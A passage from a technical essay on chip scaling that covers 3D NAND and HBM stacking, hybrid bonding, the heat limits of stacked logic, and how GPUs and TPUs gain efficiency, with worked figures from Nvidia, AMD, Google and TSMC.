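| 2018 | Toshiba and Western Digital | 96 |
| 2020 | Micron | 176 |
| 2022 | Micron | 232 |
| 2024 | SK hynix | 321 |

The number of layers grew 13-fold in 11 years, doubling about every three years. Extra layers make the holes harder to etch, so manufacturers now build the tallest stacks in several sections. But each layer still adds far less cost than a new flat chip would, so stacking continued to lower the cost per bit, as shrinking had done.

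Logic cannot use the same method because its circuits do not repeat like this. Each layer of transistors would need its own patterns and wiring, so the manufacturer would have to pay for nearly all the lithography again. The silicon that manufacturers deposit in flash holes consists of many small crystals, which slow electrons down. This is acceptable in flash, where a read takes tens of microseconds, but it would make a processor far too slow. Growing better crystals for an upper layer usually takes temperatures that would damage the wires below. Heat is also a problem when the chip is running, because a processor's circuits switch constantly, whereas most flash cells are idle at any moment.

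Stacking lowers the cost per bit of flash, but not of HBM. A stack of 12 DRAM dies requires 12 finished dies, plus the cost of thinning and joining them. The benefit of stacking them is that more memory fits next to the processor.

### The limits of taller stacks

JEDEC, which sets memory standards, allows an HBM4 stack to be 775 micrometres high, up from 720 for HBM3E. The processor's wafer is also 775 micrometres thick, so a taller stack would rise above the processor next to it. Each layer, including the joint below it, can be about 60 micrometres thick in a stack of 12 memory dies and a base die, or about 46 if there are 16 memory dies.

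Every extra die in a memory stack adds a joint that can fail, just as every extra part does in a package of chiplets. If the yield is 99 percent per joint, it falls to 92 percent for a stack of eight dies, 89 percent for 12 and 85 percent for 16.

Hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper, would remove the gaps that microbumps leave between dies. If those gaps are 7 micrometres, as in one Samsung design, the space saved in a stack of 16 would hold about three more dies. But the two surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean, since a single particle can keep them apart over an area much wider than itself. If each joint had a 97 percent chance of succeeding, 61 percent of 16-die stacks would work. JEDEC raised the height limit, which gave manufacturers room to keep using microbumps, and SK hynix does not expect to adopt hybrid bonding before HBM5, according to Silicon Almanac.

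The speed of each line was a problem in 2026 too. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and then raised the figure to 20.5. In January 2026 the company promised 22, but by the autumn it had lowered this to 19.2 and cut the link between GPUs from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. The eight memory stacks have 16,384 data lines, so each line would have needed to run at 10.7 gigabits per second to reach 22 terabytes per second, compared with 9.4 for 19.2. The final figure is still above the HBM4 standard and 48 percent higher than Nvidia's first plan, but it lowers the maximum speed of text generation by 13 percent compared with the January target.

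*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) presents the cut as forced. Nvidia calls the older figures preliminary targets and has not said whether problems with HBM4 were the cause, as PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* points out. Supply may partly explain why the memory in a version with eight GPUs fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. That is about 250 gigabytes per GPU, and Nexithon Technologies infers from this figure that Nvidia left out one memory stack in eight.

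### Rubin Ultra's smaller memory

In August 2026, the news site The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three samples of Rubin Ultra with different amounts of memory, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes instead of the planned terabyte. 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, notes that these smaller amounts are 11 to 33 percent less than Rubin has.

The research firm TrendForce listed the options in a note carried by 华尔街见闻's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. The original design used 12-die stacks of HBM4E, and Nvidia was now also considering eight-die stacks and a return to HBM4. With eight stacks per processor, 24-gigabit dies for HBM4 and 32-gigabit dies for HBM4E, the options come to:

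| Memory | Dies per stack | Total capacity | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E | 12 | 384 GB | 29–33 TB/s |
| HBM4E | 8 | 256 GB | 29–33 TB/s |
| HBM4, improved | 12 | 288 GB | 23–25 TB/s |
| HBM4, improved | 8 | 192 GB | 23–25 TB/s |

The two reported capacities exactly match the options with eight dies per stack. With the 16 stacks of the original four-die processor, 192 gigabytes would mean only four dies per stack, which is not among TrendForce's options. The samples therefore fit the reported two-die Rubin Ultra better. If they are for that version, half of the original terabyte disappeared because Nvidia halved the processor, and comparing the new figures with one terabyte exaggerates the cut to its memory.

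Shorter stacks save money without reducing peak bandwidth. According to Yoon and colleagues, four dies are enough for an HBM4 stack's full nominal bandwidth, and additional dies add only capacity. Analysts at Bernstein warned of HBM4 prices tripling to $53 per gigabyte, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. At that price, cutting memory from 384 to 256 gigabytes would save about $6,800 per processor. It would also let the same number of memory dies supply 50 percent more processors, which matters while HBM is scarce. TrendForce adds that manufacturers might not achieve a good yield on 12-die HBM4E in time. The move to eight-die stacks that Wang reported in September would fit the priorities TrendForce describes, which are first the speed of each line and then the number of GPUs shipped.

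Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, expects that with less memory on each GPU, customers might have to reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs. In a four-bit format, the weights of a model with two trillion parameters take up one terabyte. They would fit on three GPUs with 384 gigabytes each, but would need four with 256 or six with 192. These counts leave out the memory needed for users' conversations.

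## Stacking logic on logic

Stacking the processor's own dies also lets a package hold more transistors. It doesn't require a larger interposer, so it avoids the bending that reportedly ended Nvidia's four-die Rubin Ultra. It also shortens wires. A square die of 800 square millimetres is about 28 millimetres on a side, so a signal that follows two sides to reach the opposite corner travels 57 millimetres. If the die is split into two layers of 400 square millimetres, each side is 20 millimetres and the longest path falls to 40. At 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre, that saves 1.7 picojoules for each bit that crosses the whole processor, but the main objection to stacking is heat.

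### Side by side, stacked or grown

In a 2.5D package, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, as Rubin's two do, and each has its own surface facing the cooler. In a 3D stack, the manufacturer finishes the dies separately and joins them face to face or face to back. The face is the side with the transistors and wiring. Through-silicon vias carry power and signals through any die in the way.

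In monolithic 3D integration, the manufacturer instead builds a second layer of transistors directly above the first, on the same wafer. Lithography aligns each layer with the one below, so the vertical connections can be about as fine as ordinary wires, and no dies need to be thinned or bonded. But the first layer's wiring can withstand only about 400 °C, and making fast transistors above it requires higher temperatures. Flash memory makers accept slow transistors so that they can stack many layers. Complementary transistors are stacked only as a single pair, with shared wiring above both.

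Much of the evidence on full layers of logic and memory grown together still comes from simulations. *M3D-FLOW* (2026) models DRAM layers above a logic layer whose heat can escape only upwards, through the memory. The design stays within the memory's temperature limit by using stochastic computing, which represents numbers as random streams of bits and so needs simpler circuits that draw less power.

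### How hybrid bonding works

Most stacks of finished dies have been connected with microbumps, which are made of solder. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *bumps vs hybrid bonding for advanced packaging*, the most advanced microbumps are 25 micrometres wide and 15 micrometres apart, giving a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps) of 40 micrometres. Solder spreads when it melts, so bumps that are too close together can touch. Hybrid bonding avoids this problem because it uses no solder.

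The manufacturer first covers each face with an insulator, usually silicon oxide, with small copper pads set into it, and polishes the surface. The height of the oxide can vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and the copper must end a few nanometres below it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). The manufacturer then treats the oxide so that it sticks more readily and presses the two faces together at room temperature. Weak forces between the oxide surfaces hold them in place, leaving a tiny gap between the copper pads. Heating the stack to 200–300 °C strengthens the oxide bond and makes the copper expand until the pads meet and join.

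Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree, so a pad half a micrometre thick grows by only about 2 nanometres when it warms by 280 degrees. Lin and Chen (2024) put the expansion at a few tens of nanometres or less. A Samsung engineer explained to Samuel K. Moore (2024), in *Hybrid Bonding Plays Starring Role in 3D Chips*, that the pads never touch if the gap between them is too wide, and that the copper pushes the wafers apart if it is too narrow.

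Manufacturers can bond two whole wafers and then cut them up, which gives the finest pitch because they align the wafers only once. But this bonds some good dies to bad ones. If 80 percent of the dies on each wafer work and the defects are independent, only 64 percent of the pairs will have two working dies. Placing tested dies one at a time avoids this waste and allows dies of different sizes, but a machine places only about 1,600 to 2,000 per hour.

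Pads on a square grid with a pitch of p micrometres have a density of

connections per square millimetre = (1,000 ÷ p)².

Halving the pitch therefore gives four times as many connections.

| Type of connection | Pitch (micrometres) | Connections per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's first Foveros stacks, microbumps | 50 | 400 |
| Advanced microbumps | 40 | 625 |
| AMD's stacked cache, hybrid bonds | 9 | 12,300 |
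| TSMC, 2025 | 6 | 27,800 |
| TSMC, planned for 2029 | 4.5 | 49,400 |
| Wafer-to-wafer research, 2026 | 0.2 | 25 million |

Shrinking the pitch from 40 micrometres with microbumps to 9 micrometres with hybrid bonds fits about 20 times as many connections in the same area. AMD claims more than 15 times the density of microbump stacking and more than three times the energy efficiency. TechSpot's *AMD shows off more 3D-stacking technologies at Hot Chips 33* says the main comparison is with Intel's 50-micrometre bumps, but that pitch would give a 31-fold increase in density. The 36-micrometre pitch Intel was planning at the time would give a 16-fold increase, which is closer to AMD's claim.

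Some connections have to supply power rather than carry data. The density also depends on which way the dies face. Tom's Hardware reports TSMC's 2026 figures as about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for dies bonded face to face, but only about 1,500 for dies stacked face to back, where signals have to pass through the silicon.

### From stacked cache to stacked GPUs

AMD's first hybrid-bonded product, 3D V-Cache, reached the market in 2022. AMD placed a 41-square-millimetre die with 64 megabytes of SRAM on an 81-square-millimetre processor die that already had 32 megabytes, tripling the cache. The connection carries 2 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Unveils More Ryzen 3D Packaging and V-Cache Details at Hot Chips*. The extra die covered only the existing cache in the middle of the processor. AMD covered the cores with plain silicon to create a flat top surface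 and conduct heat to the cooler.

Even so, AMD had to limit the clock speed, according to PC Gamer's *AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D processor*. In 2024 it turned the stack over, putting the cache underneath and the hot cores next to the cooler. The base clock rose by 500 MHz to 4.7 GHz and the maximum by 200 MHz to 5.2 GHz, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D Review*. The cores were also a newer design, which may explain part of the increase.

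The benefit of stacked cache depends on the program. In Chips and Cheese's *AMD's 9800X3D*, two programs that wait mostly for memory ran 7.5 and 15 percent faster on the 9800X3D than on AMD's 9950X, which has no stacked cache. Stacked cache reduces this waiting but adds no arithmetic circuits, and a program limited by arithmetic did better on the 9950X because of its higher clock speed.

AMD's accelerators put more of the processor into the stack. The MI300, released in 2023, already stacked compute dies on input/output dies. In the MI455X, launched in July 2026, AMD bonds eight compute dies made at TSMC's N2 node to two larger dies made at N3P, four on each. Each lower die holds 96 megabytes of cache and the wiring that connects the compute dies to each other and to memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. As in its 2019 server chips,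 AMD uses the newest node only for the circuits that gain most from it. CoWoS-L joins the two stacks to each other, to 12 stacks of HBM and to two more dies for external connections.

The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, 72 percent more than its predecessor. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) credits much of this increase to the N2 node. Nvidia's Rubin has slightly more transistors without stacking any logic, so stacking has not yet given AMD more transistors per processor than its main competitor. Stacking has let AMD make each layer at the node that suits it, with very short connections between layers.

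Nvidia plans to go further with Feynman, due in 2028, by stacking several GPU dies. Jensen Huang confirmed this at GTC in March 2026, according to heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Nvidia has not published how it will divide the work between the layers. Stacking two full layers of arithmetic would be new for an AI processor, while placing arithmetic above cache would resemble the MI455X. According to a supply-chain report in 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU"Feynman"使用台积电A16制程* (2026), Nvidia is expected to use TSMC's A16 node and TSMC's hybrid-bonding process, SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

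SoIC can currently put N3P dies on N4 dies. TSMC plans to bond N2P to N2P by 2028 and A14 to A14 in 2029, so both layers could then use the newest logic. TSMC says the A14 stack will have 1.8 times as many data connections per area as a stack of two N2 dies. The planned reduction in pitch from 6 to 4.5 micrometres accounts for almost exactly this increase, since (6 ÷ 4.5)² is 1.78.

### Twice the heat through the same surface

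Suppose an 800-square-millimetre die uses 800 watts, or 100 watts per square centimetre, and liquid at 40 °C cools it from above. If the die runs 0.3 °C hotter than the liquid for each watt per square centimetre, it settles at 40 + 100 × 0.3 = 70 °C.

With a second identical die underneath, 200 watts must leave through each square centimetre, and the upper die reaches 100 °C. The lower die is hotter because its heat must first cross the bond, the wiring and the upper die. If that path adds 0.04 degrees per watt per square centimetre, the lower die reaches 104 °C. Processors usually have to slow down at around 100 °C.

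The bond accounts for little of those extra 4 degrees. In *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) heated a polished six-die stack with laser pulses and measured how quickly the heat spread. One layer of pads was 25 percent copper and should have had a thermal conductivity of about 100 watts per metre per degree, but it measured between 1.8 and 4.3. The team suspects that the causes are resistance at the bonding interface, a poorly conducting film beside it and the scattering of electrons in such small pieces of copper.

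But the layer is only 450 nanometres thick. At 100 watts per square centimetre, its measured resistance produces a temperature difference of 0.15 degrees, and the layer of smaller pads on the other side adds about 0.4 degrees. Microbumps with filler between them would add roughly 8 to 15 degrees. Hybrid bonding therefore solves much of the problem of moving heat between dies, but both dies still share one cooled surface.

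A stack can also have hot spots that its average temperature doesn't show. Its dies are thin, so they spread less heat sideways than a thick die would before the heat reaches the cooler. *Tasa* (2025), a simulation of DRAM bonded to an AI processor, found differences of only 1 to 2 degrees between layers, but up to 11.1 degrees between regions of the processor die, compared with 2.5 in a flat design. Two layers of logic can be worse because a hot block in one may lie directly above a hot block in the other. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) cites an analysis of a commercial processor in which simply folding the design into layers made the heat problem worse. Dividing the design with temperature in mind avoided much of that effect.

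Imec simulated an especially difficult case, in which four HBM stacks, each of 12 DRAM dies, sat on top of a GPU and beneath the cooler while the GPU trained an AI model. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), the GPU peaked at 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory sat beside it under the same cooling. The peak fell to 70.8 °C with a combination of changes, including merging the memory stacks, improving the silicon that conducts heat away, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU.

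Halving the GPU's clock speed cut the peak temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C but made training steps 28 percent slower. Imec says the package still delivered more performance per unit of package area than the side-by-side design, but that measure favours stacking. A customer who cares more about the performance of each expensive GPU would count the slowdown as a loss. The study also stacked memory, rather than more logic, on the GPU, so it tests how hard it is to cool a buried GPU but not the effect of adding a second GPU.

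### Cooler layers, slower clocks and better cooling

Putting cache in the lower die is the most established remedy. Under the same assumptions, a lower die that gives off 10 watts per square centimetre instead of 100 warms the whole stack by only about 3 degrees.

| Arrangement | Heat through the surface (W/cm²) | Upper die | Lower die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compute die | 100 | 70 °C | – |
| Compute above cache | 110 | 73 °C | 73 °C |
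| Two compute dies, full power | 200 | 100 °C | 104 °C |
| Two compute dies, half power each | 100 | 70 °C | 72 °C |
| Two compute dies, full power, cooling path twice as good | 200 | 70 °C | 74 °C |

Two stacked compute dies can also run more slowly to stay within the power budget of one. If each gets half the power and the voltage can't fall, each must run at half speed, and the stack does no more arithmetic than one die at full speed. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock, power falls with the cube of the clock. Each die can then run at 79 percent of full speed, because 0.79³ is about 0.5, and the pair does 1.59 times the work of one die at full speed. The real gain lies between these cases, because the second die doubles leakage and transistors slow down sharply as the voltage approaches their threshold.

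The stack also needs power. At the same voltage and wiring resistance, the voltage drop in the wiring that supplies a 1,600-watt stack is more than twice that for a 700-watt processor. Backside power delivery reduces this loss and leaves room in the front wiring for finer bonds. Moore reports that TSMC researchers calculated that a combined measure of energy efficiency and speed could be nine times as high with backside power and 200-nanometre pads as with 400-nanometre pads. But backside power does not remove the heat generated by computation, and thinning the silicon leaves less of it to spread that heat.

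A bonded layer can also hold capacitors, which keep the voltage steady by supplying charge when demand suddenly rises. The chip designer Graphcore used such a layer, with no added logic, to raise its chip's clock speed by 40 percent without a jump in power, according to SemiAnalysis' *packaging developments from ectc*.

Better cooling would allow both layers to run at full power, but the leading processors have already made the easiest improvement, switching from air to liquid. AMD specifies direct liquid cooling for the MI455X, which draws more than 2 kilowatts, according to ServeTheHome. Halving the resistance of the cooling path again would require a more difficult change, such as cooling both sides of the package or running liquid through channels in the silicon. In heise's assessment, chipmakers have not yet worked out how to cool lower logic dies in mass production, and Feynman could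 also exceed 2 kilowatts.

In the near term, stacking mostly frees space for arithmetic. If cache and connections take up a third of a flat die, moving them to a lower layer leaves room for 1.5 times as many arithmetic circuits in the same footprint, though these also give off more heat. A second layer of arithmetic doubles the circuits, but with existing cooling the two layers would do at most about 1.6 times the work of one, and probably less. Four layers using the same total power would ideally do 2.5 times the work of one, but only if the voltage could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 volts. Stacking can therefore roughly double the logic in a package once, but each further layer adds less. As with HBM, stacking finished dies doesn't make them cheaper.

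## How GPUs and TPUs get more from each transistor

Chiplets and stacking put more transistors in a package. Accelerators, which are processors specialised for one kind of work, do more arithmetic with each transistor and each watt. In *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) argued that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on performance, and that further gains would require specialised processors.

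### The energy of an instruction

Engineers still use Horowitz's estimates of how much energy basic operations take at a 45-nanometre node. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, lists them in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
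| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the die | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 |

Reading a number from DRAM takes 173 times as much energy as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Even reading it from a small memory on the same die takes more energy than the multiplication.

Each instruction also uses energy, because the processor has to fetch it, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally puts the total for one instruction at 250 picojoules on an Arm core made at a 28-nanometre node. If the instruction adds two 16-bit integers, the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules, about 1/8,000 of the total.

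Much of the remaining energy goes into making a single program run faster. A CPU, or general-purpose processor, reorders instructions to work on several at once and predicts which way the program will branch. When a prediction is wrong, the CPU discards the work based on it. Hennessy credits the overlapping of instructions with a 10- to 20-fold speedup over 40 years. But these methods mainly help programs whose next step depends on the last result.

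### Why matrix multiplication is different

Neural networks need little of this machinery. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Computing a whole layer of neurons for many inputs mostly means multiplying two matrices. The order of the steps doesn't depend on the results, so the chip doesn't need to predict which instructions come next.

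Matrix multiplication also reuses the same numbers, which saves energy as well as memory bandwidth. If a chip reads a 32-bit weight from DRAM and uses it once, the read takes 640 picojoules and the multiplication and addition take 4.6. If the chip keeps the weight on the die and uses it 1,000 times, the read adds only 0.64 picojoules per use.

### GPUs and tensor cores

A GPU, originally a graphics chip, has thousands of simple arithmetic units and runs many threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. Nvidia's GPUs arrange threads in groups of 32 that perform the same instruction on different numbers. When one group waits for memory, the chip switches to another, so it stays busy without predicting what comes next.

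The overhead is still large if each instruction does little. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect its numbers, compared with 1.5 picojoules for one FP16 multiplication and addition. Nvidia therefore added instructions that each do more work. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores, which multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add the result to a third in one instruction. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so the instruction performs 128 operations.

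| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of the total | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Tensor core, FP16 | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.1 |

Dally's slides give the overhead as 2,000, 500 and 22 percent. The first two figures are percentages of the energy used for arithmetic alone, while the last appears to be a percentage of the total. When all three are measured the same way, the energy per operation falls 14-fold.

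Dally puts the overhead in the GPUs Nvidia was shipping in 2026 at about 11 percent. If that is a share of total energy, removing it would allow only 12 percent more work for the same energy. In Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally claims that complex instructions make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while keeping them programmable. The low overhead supports this claim for instructions, but the estimates leave out some of the energy needed to move data around the chip.

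### How a systolic array works

The tensor processing unit (TPU) is Google's accelerator for neural networks. It reduces data movement with a systolic array, a grid of cells that work in step and pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) describes each cell as basically a multiply-and-add circuit with a little logic to store and forward data. Because the cells are simple, a systolic array fits more multipliers into the same area than a GPU does.

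In the first TPU, each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while running totals move down. Suppose the inputs form a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights form one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The upper row of cells holds 5 and 6 and receives 1, then 3. The lower row holds 7 and 8 and receives 2, then 4, starting one cycle later so that each input arrives at the same time as the running total it contributes to.

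| Cycle | Upper left (weight 5) | Upper right (weight 6) | Lower left (weight 7) | Lower right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

In cycle 2, for example, the input 1 has moved right to the cell with weight 6, and the total of 5 has moved down to the cell with weight 7. The lower cells produce the finished matrix, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

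The array reads each input from memory once but uses it in two multiplications. The first TPU has 256 cells in each row, so one read supplies 256 multiplications. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google chose this design because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic.

In the example, the cells are busy only half the time because the array has to fill and empty. With B rows of inputs and n × n cells, a single multiplication takes B + 2(n − 1) cycles. A TPU avoids most of this delay by sending each block of inputs immediately after the previous one.

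### The first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as much data-centre capacity. It designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, and had the chip in its data centres by 2015. The chip only ran networks that Google had already trained on GPUs. Its array performed a multiplication and an addition in every cell on every cycle:

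256 × 256 cells × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second = 92 trillion operations per second.

Control circuits took up 2 percent of the die, compared with 30 percent for arithmetic and 37 percent for data buffers. Google tested the chip against processors it was using at the time, on six applications that represented 95 percent of its neural-network workload outside training.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU (one die) | First TPU |
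|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak (trillion operations per second) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Average speed relative to the CPU | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average weighted by Google's actual use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was on average 13 to 15 times as fast as the K80 GPU, although both were 28-nanometre chips. Part of the advantage came from the TPU's use of 8-bit integers, whereas the GPU's peak speed is for floating-point arithmetic. Google's need for fast answers also held the GPU back. To meet a 7-millisecond limit on one application, the GPU had to process small batches, which held it to 37 percent of its maximum throughput. These conditions favoured the TPU, which Google had designed for them, but one of the six applications ran no faster on it than on the GPU.

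The TPU's main weakness was its slow memory. One application, from the most heavily used type of network, used each weight 200 times per read. The memory supplied 34 billion bytes of weights per second, which could support at most 34 billion × 200 × 2, or 13.6 trillion, operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, about 13 percent of the TPU's peak. They estimated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed.

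A larger array would not have helped. One network used a 600 × 600 matrix, which the TPU processed as nine blocks of 256 × 256 in 18 microseconds. An array of 512 × 512 cells would have needed only four blocks, but much of their area would have been padding and each would have taken four times as long to load, raising the total to 32 microseconds.

Specialised hardware also risks becoming obsolete when algorithms change. About a third of the first TPU's work came from types of neural network that large language models don't use. The design remained useful because most of the computation in these newer models is also matrix multiplication.

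### Google's eighth generation

Google now designs separate TPUs for different stages of AI work. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the two it announced in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running trained models.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed (trillion operations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
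| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Working memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| FP4 operations per byte to reach the peak | 1,930 | 1,170 |

The 8i has less arithmetic capacity and more memory bandwidth, which suits text generation. It also has a circuit that combines results from different cores, which Google says makes these steps on the chip five times as fast. The 8t instead keeps the SparseCore unit, which handles irregular lookups in large tables of data. Both chips contain specialised circuits for work that a systolic array does badly.

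Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says that a full group of 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of a group of the previous generation, Ironwood. An Ironwood group of 9,216 chips performs 42.5 quintillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), or about 4,600 trillion per chip. The 8t's peak per chip is 2.7 times as high, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), which doubles the speed of its matrix unit. In 8-bit arithmetic, its peak would be about 6,300 trillion, only 1.4 times Ironwood's.

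Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, announced two more versions in November. The 8tx is for secure computing on confidential data. The 8i Max has twice the arithmetic, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of the 8i because it puts two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The gain comes from more silicon, not from more work per transistor. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four versions as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available.

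### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In a 2023 talk, Dally divided the growth in the peak speed of Nvidia's chips into four factors. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 reached 4,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, about 1,000 times as many.

| Source of growth | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
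| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Shorter number formats let a chip fit more multipliers into the same area and run them on the same power. Chips can also exploit sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version works when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so users usually have to remove weights from the network first.

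Multiplied together, the four factors account for the full 1,000-fold gain, although the die also grew from 561 to 814 square millimetres and the maximum power rose from 235 to 700 watts. Dally explained in 2026 that his factor for manufacturing measures performance per watt. If speed rises in proportion to power, manufacturing and the extra power together account for a factor of 7.4. That leaves a factor of about 136 for formats, instructions and sparsity combined, instead of the 400 in the table.

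Dividing 1,000 by the other three factors also gives exactly 12.5. The figure may have been calculated as a remainder, as "cleverness" was in Moore's 1975 calculation, although the 14-fold saving in the energy estimates suggests that it is about the right size.

Transistor counts and clock rates give a different breakdown of the gain. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X and runs at about 2.5 times the clock rate, which together could supply a 28-fold gain, close to the factor of 31 that Dally attributes to manufacturing and complex instructions combined. The two accounts are compatible because the added transistors provided more arithmetic circuits, and the complex instructions saved enough energy to run them.

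The thousandfold gain is also between peak speeds, which few programs reach. Without sparsity, the gain falls to 500-fold. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores, the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second, only 17 times the K20X's speed. Memory bandwidth grew about 13-fold, so programs limited mainly by bandwidth sped up by far less than a thousandfold.

By 2026 Dally had extended the account to Blackwell, with a gain of 5,000-fold in 12 years. Dally credits a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and 2 to the second die, which leaves 13 for complex instructions. Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit" by calling two dies one GPU. The factor for complex instructions has hardly changed since the H100, and most of the extra gain comes from FP4 and the second die.

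### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that specialisation will eventually stop delivering large gains. Their argument has four premises:

1. Specialisation improves how a chip uses a given budget of transistors, area and power.
2. A fixed calculation can be arranged on a chip in only so many ways, so improvements shrink as designers use up the best ones.
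3. Accelerators have improved mainly because their transistors improved.
4. Transistors will soon stop improving. The paper expected 5 nanometres to be the last node.

If all four hold, accelerators will eventually have only small design improvements left, and these will run out too. To test how much accelerators owed to their transistors, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the datasheets of 2,613 CPUs and GPUs to estimate how fast a chip should be given its size, node, clock rate and power. They then calculated

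specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the physical chip alone.

Bitcoin-mining chips had become 510 times as fast per unit of area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the return was only about 1.7. Video decoders processed up to 64 times as many pixels per second, but the fastest designs had returns below 1. In five tests based on three games, graphics chips produced four to six times as many frames per second as six years earlier, but the returns were only 0.95 to 1.44. Neural networks on reprogrammable chips were the main exception, with returns of up to 6. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these to level off too as the field matured, and projected that such chips would speed up by only another factor of 2.1 to 3.4 by the time transistors stopped shrinking.

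The blog Computer Architecture Today gives two reasons for low returns. A Bitcoin miner repeats one fixed function, which leaves little to redesign. Graphics chips gain mostly by doing more work in parallel, but that takes more transistors, and power limits how many can run at once. Dally took the opposite view later in 2019, writing on a slide in *The Future of Computing* that accelerators "can continue scaling" both performance and performance per watt, even though manufacturing no longer helps.

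The prediction about the last node was wrong. TSMC has since introduced N3 and N2, and chipmakers have added more dies to each package. The claim that accelerators depend on transistors has held up much better. The table compares Nvidia's chips in FP16 without sparsity.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Peak FP16 speed (trillion operations per second) | Operations per second per transistor |
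|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 21.2 | 1,400 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 125 | 5,900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 312 | 5,800 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 12,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 4,000 | 11,900 |

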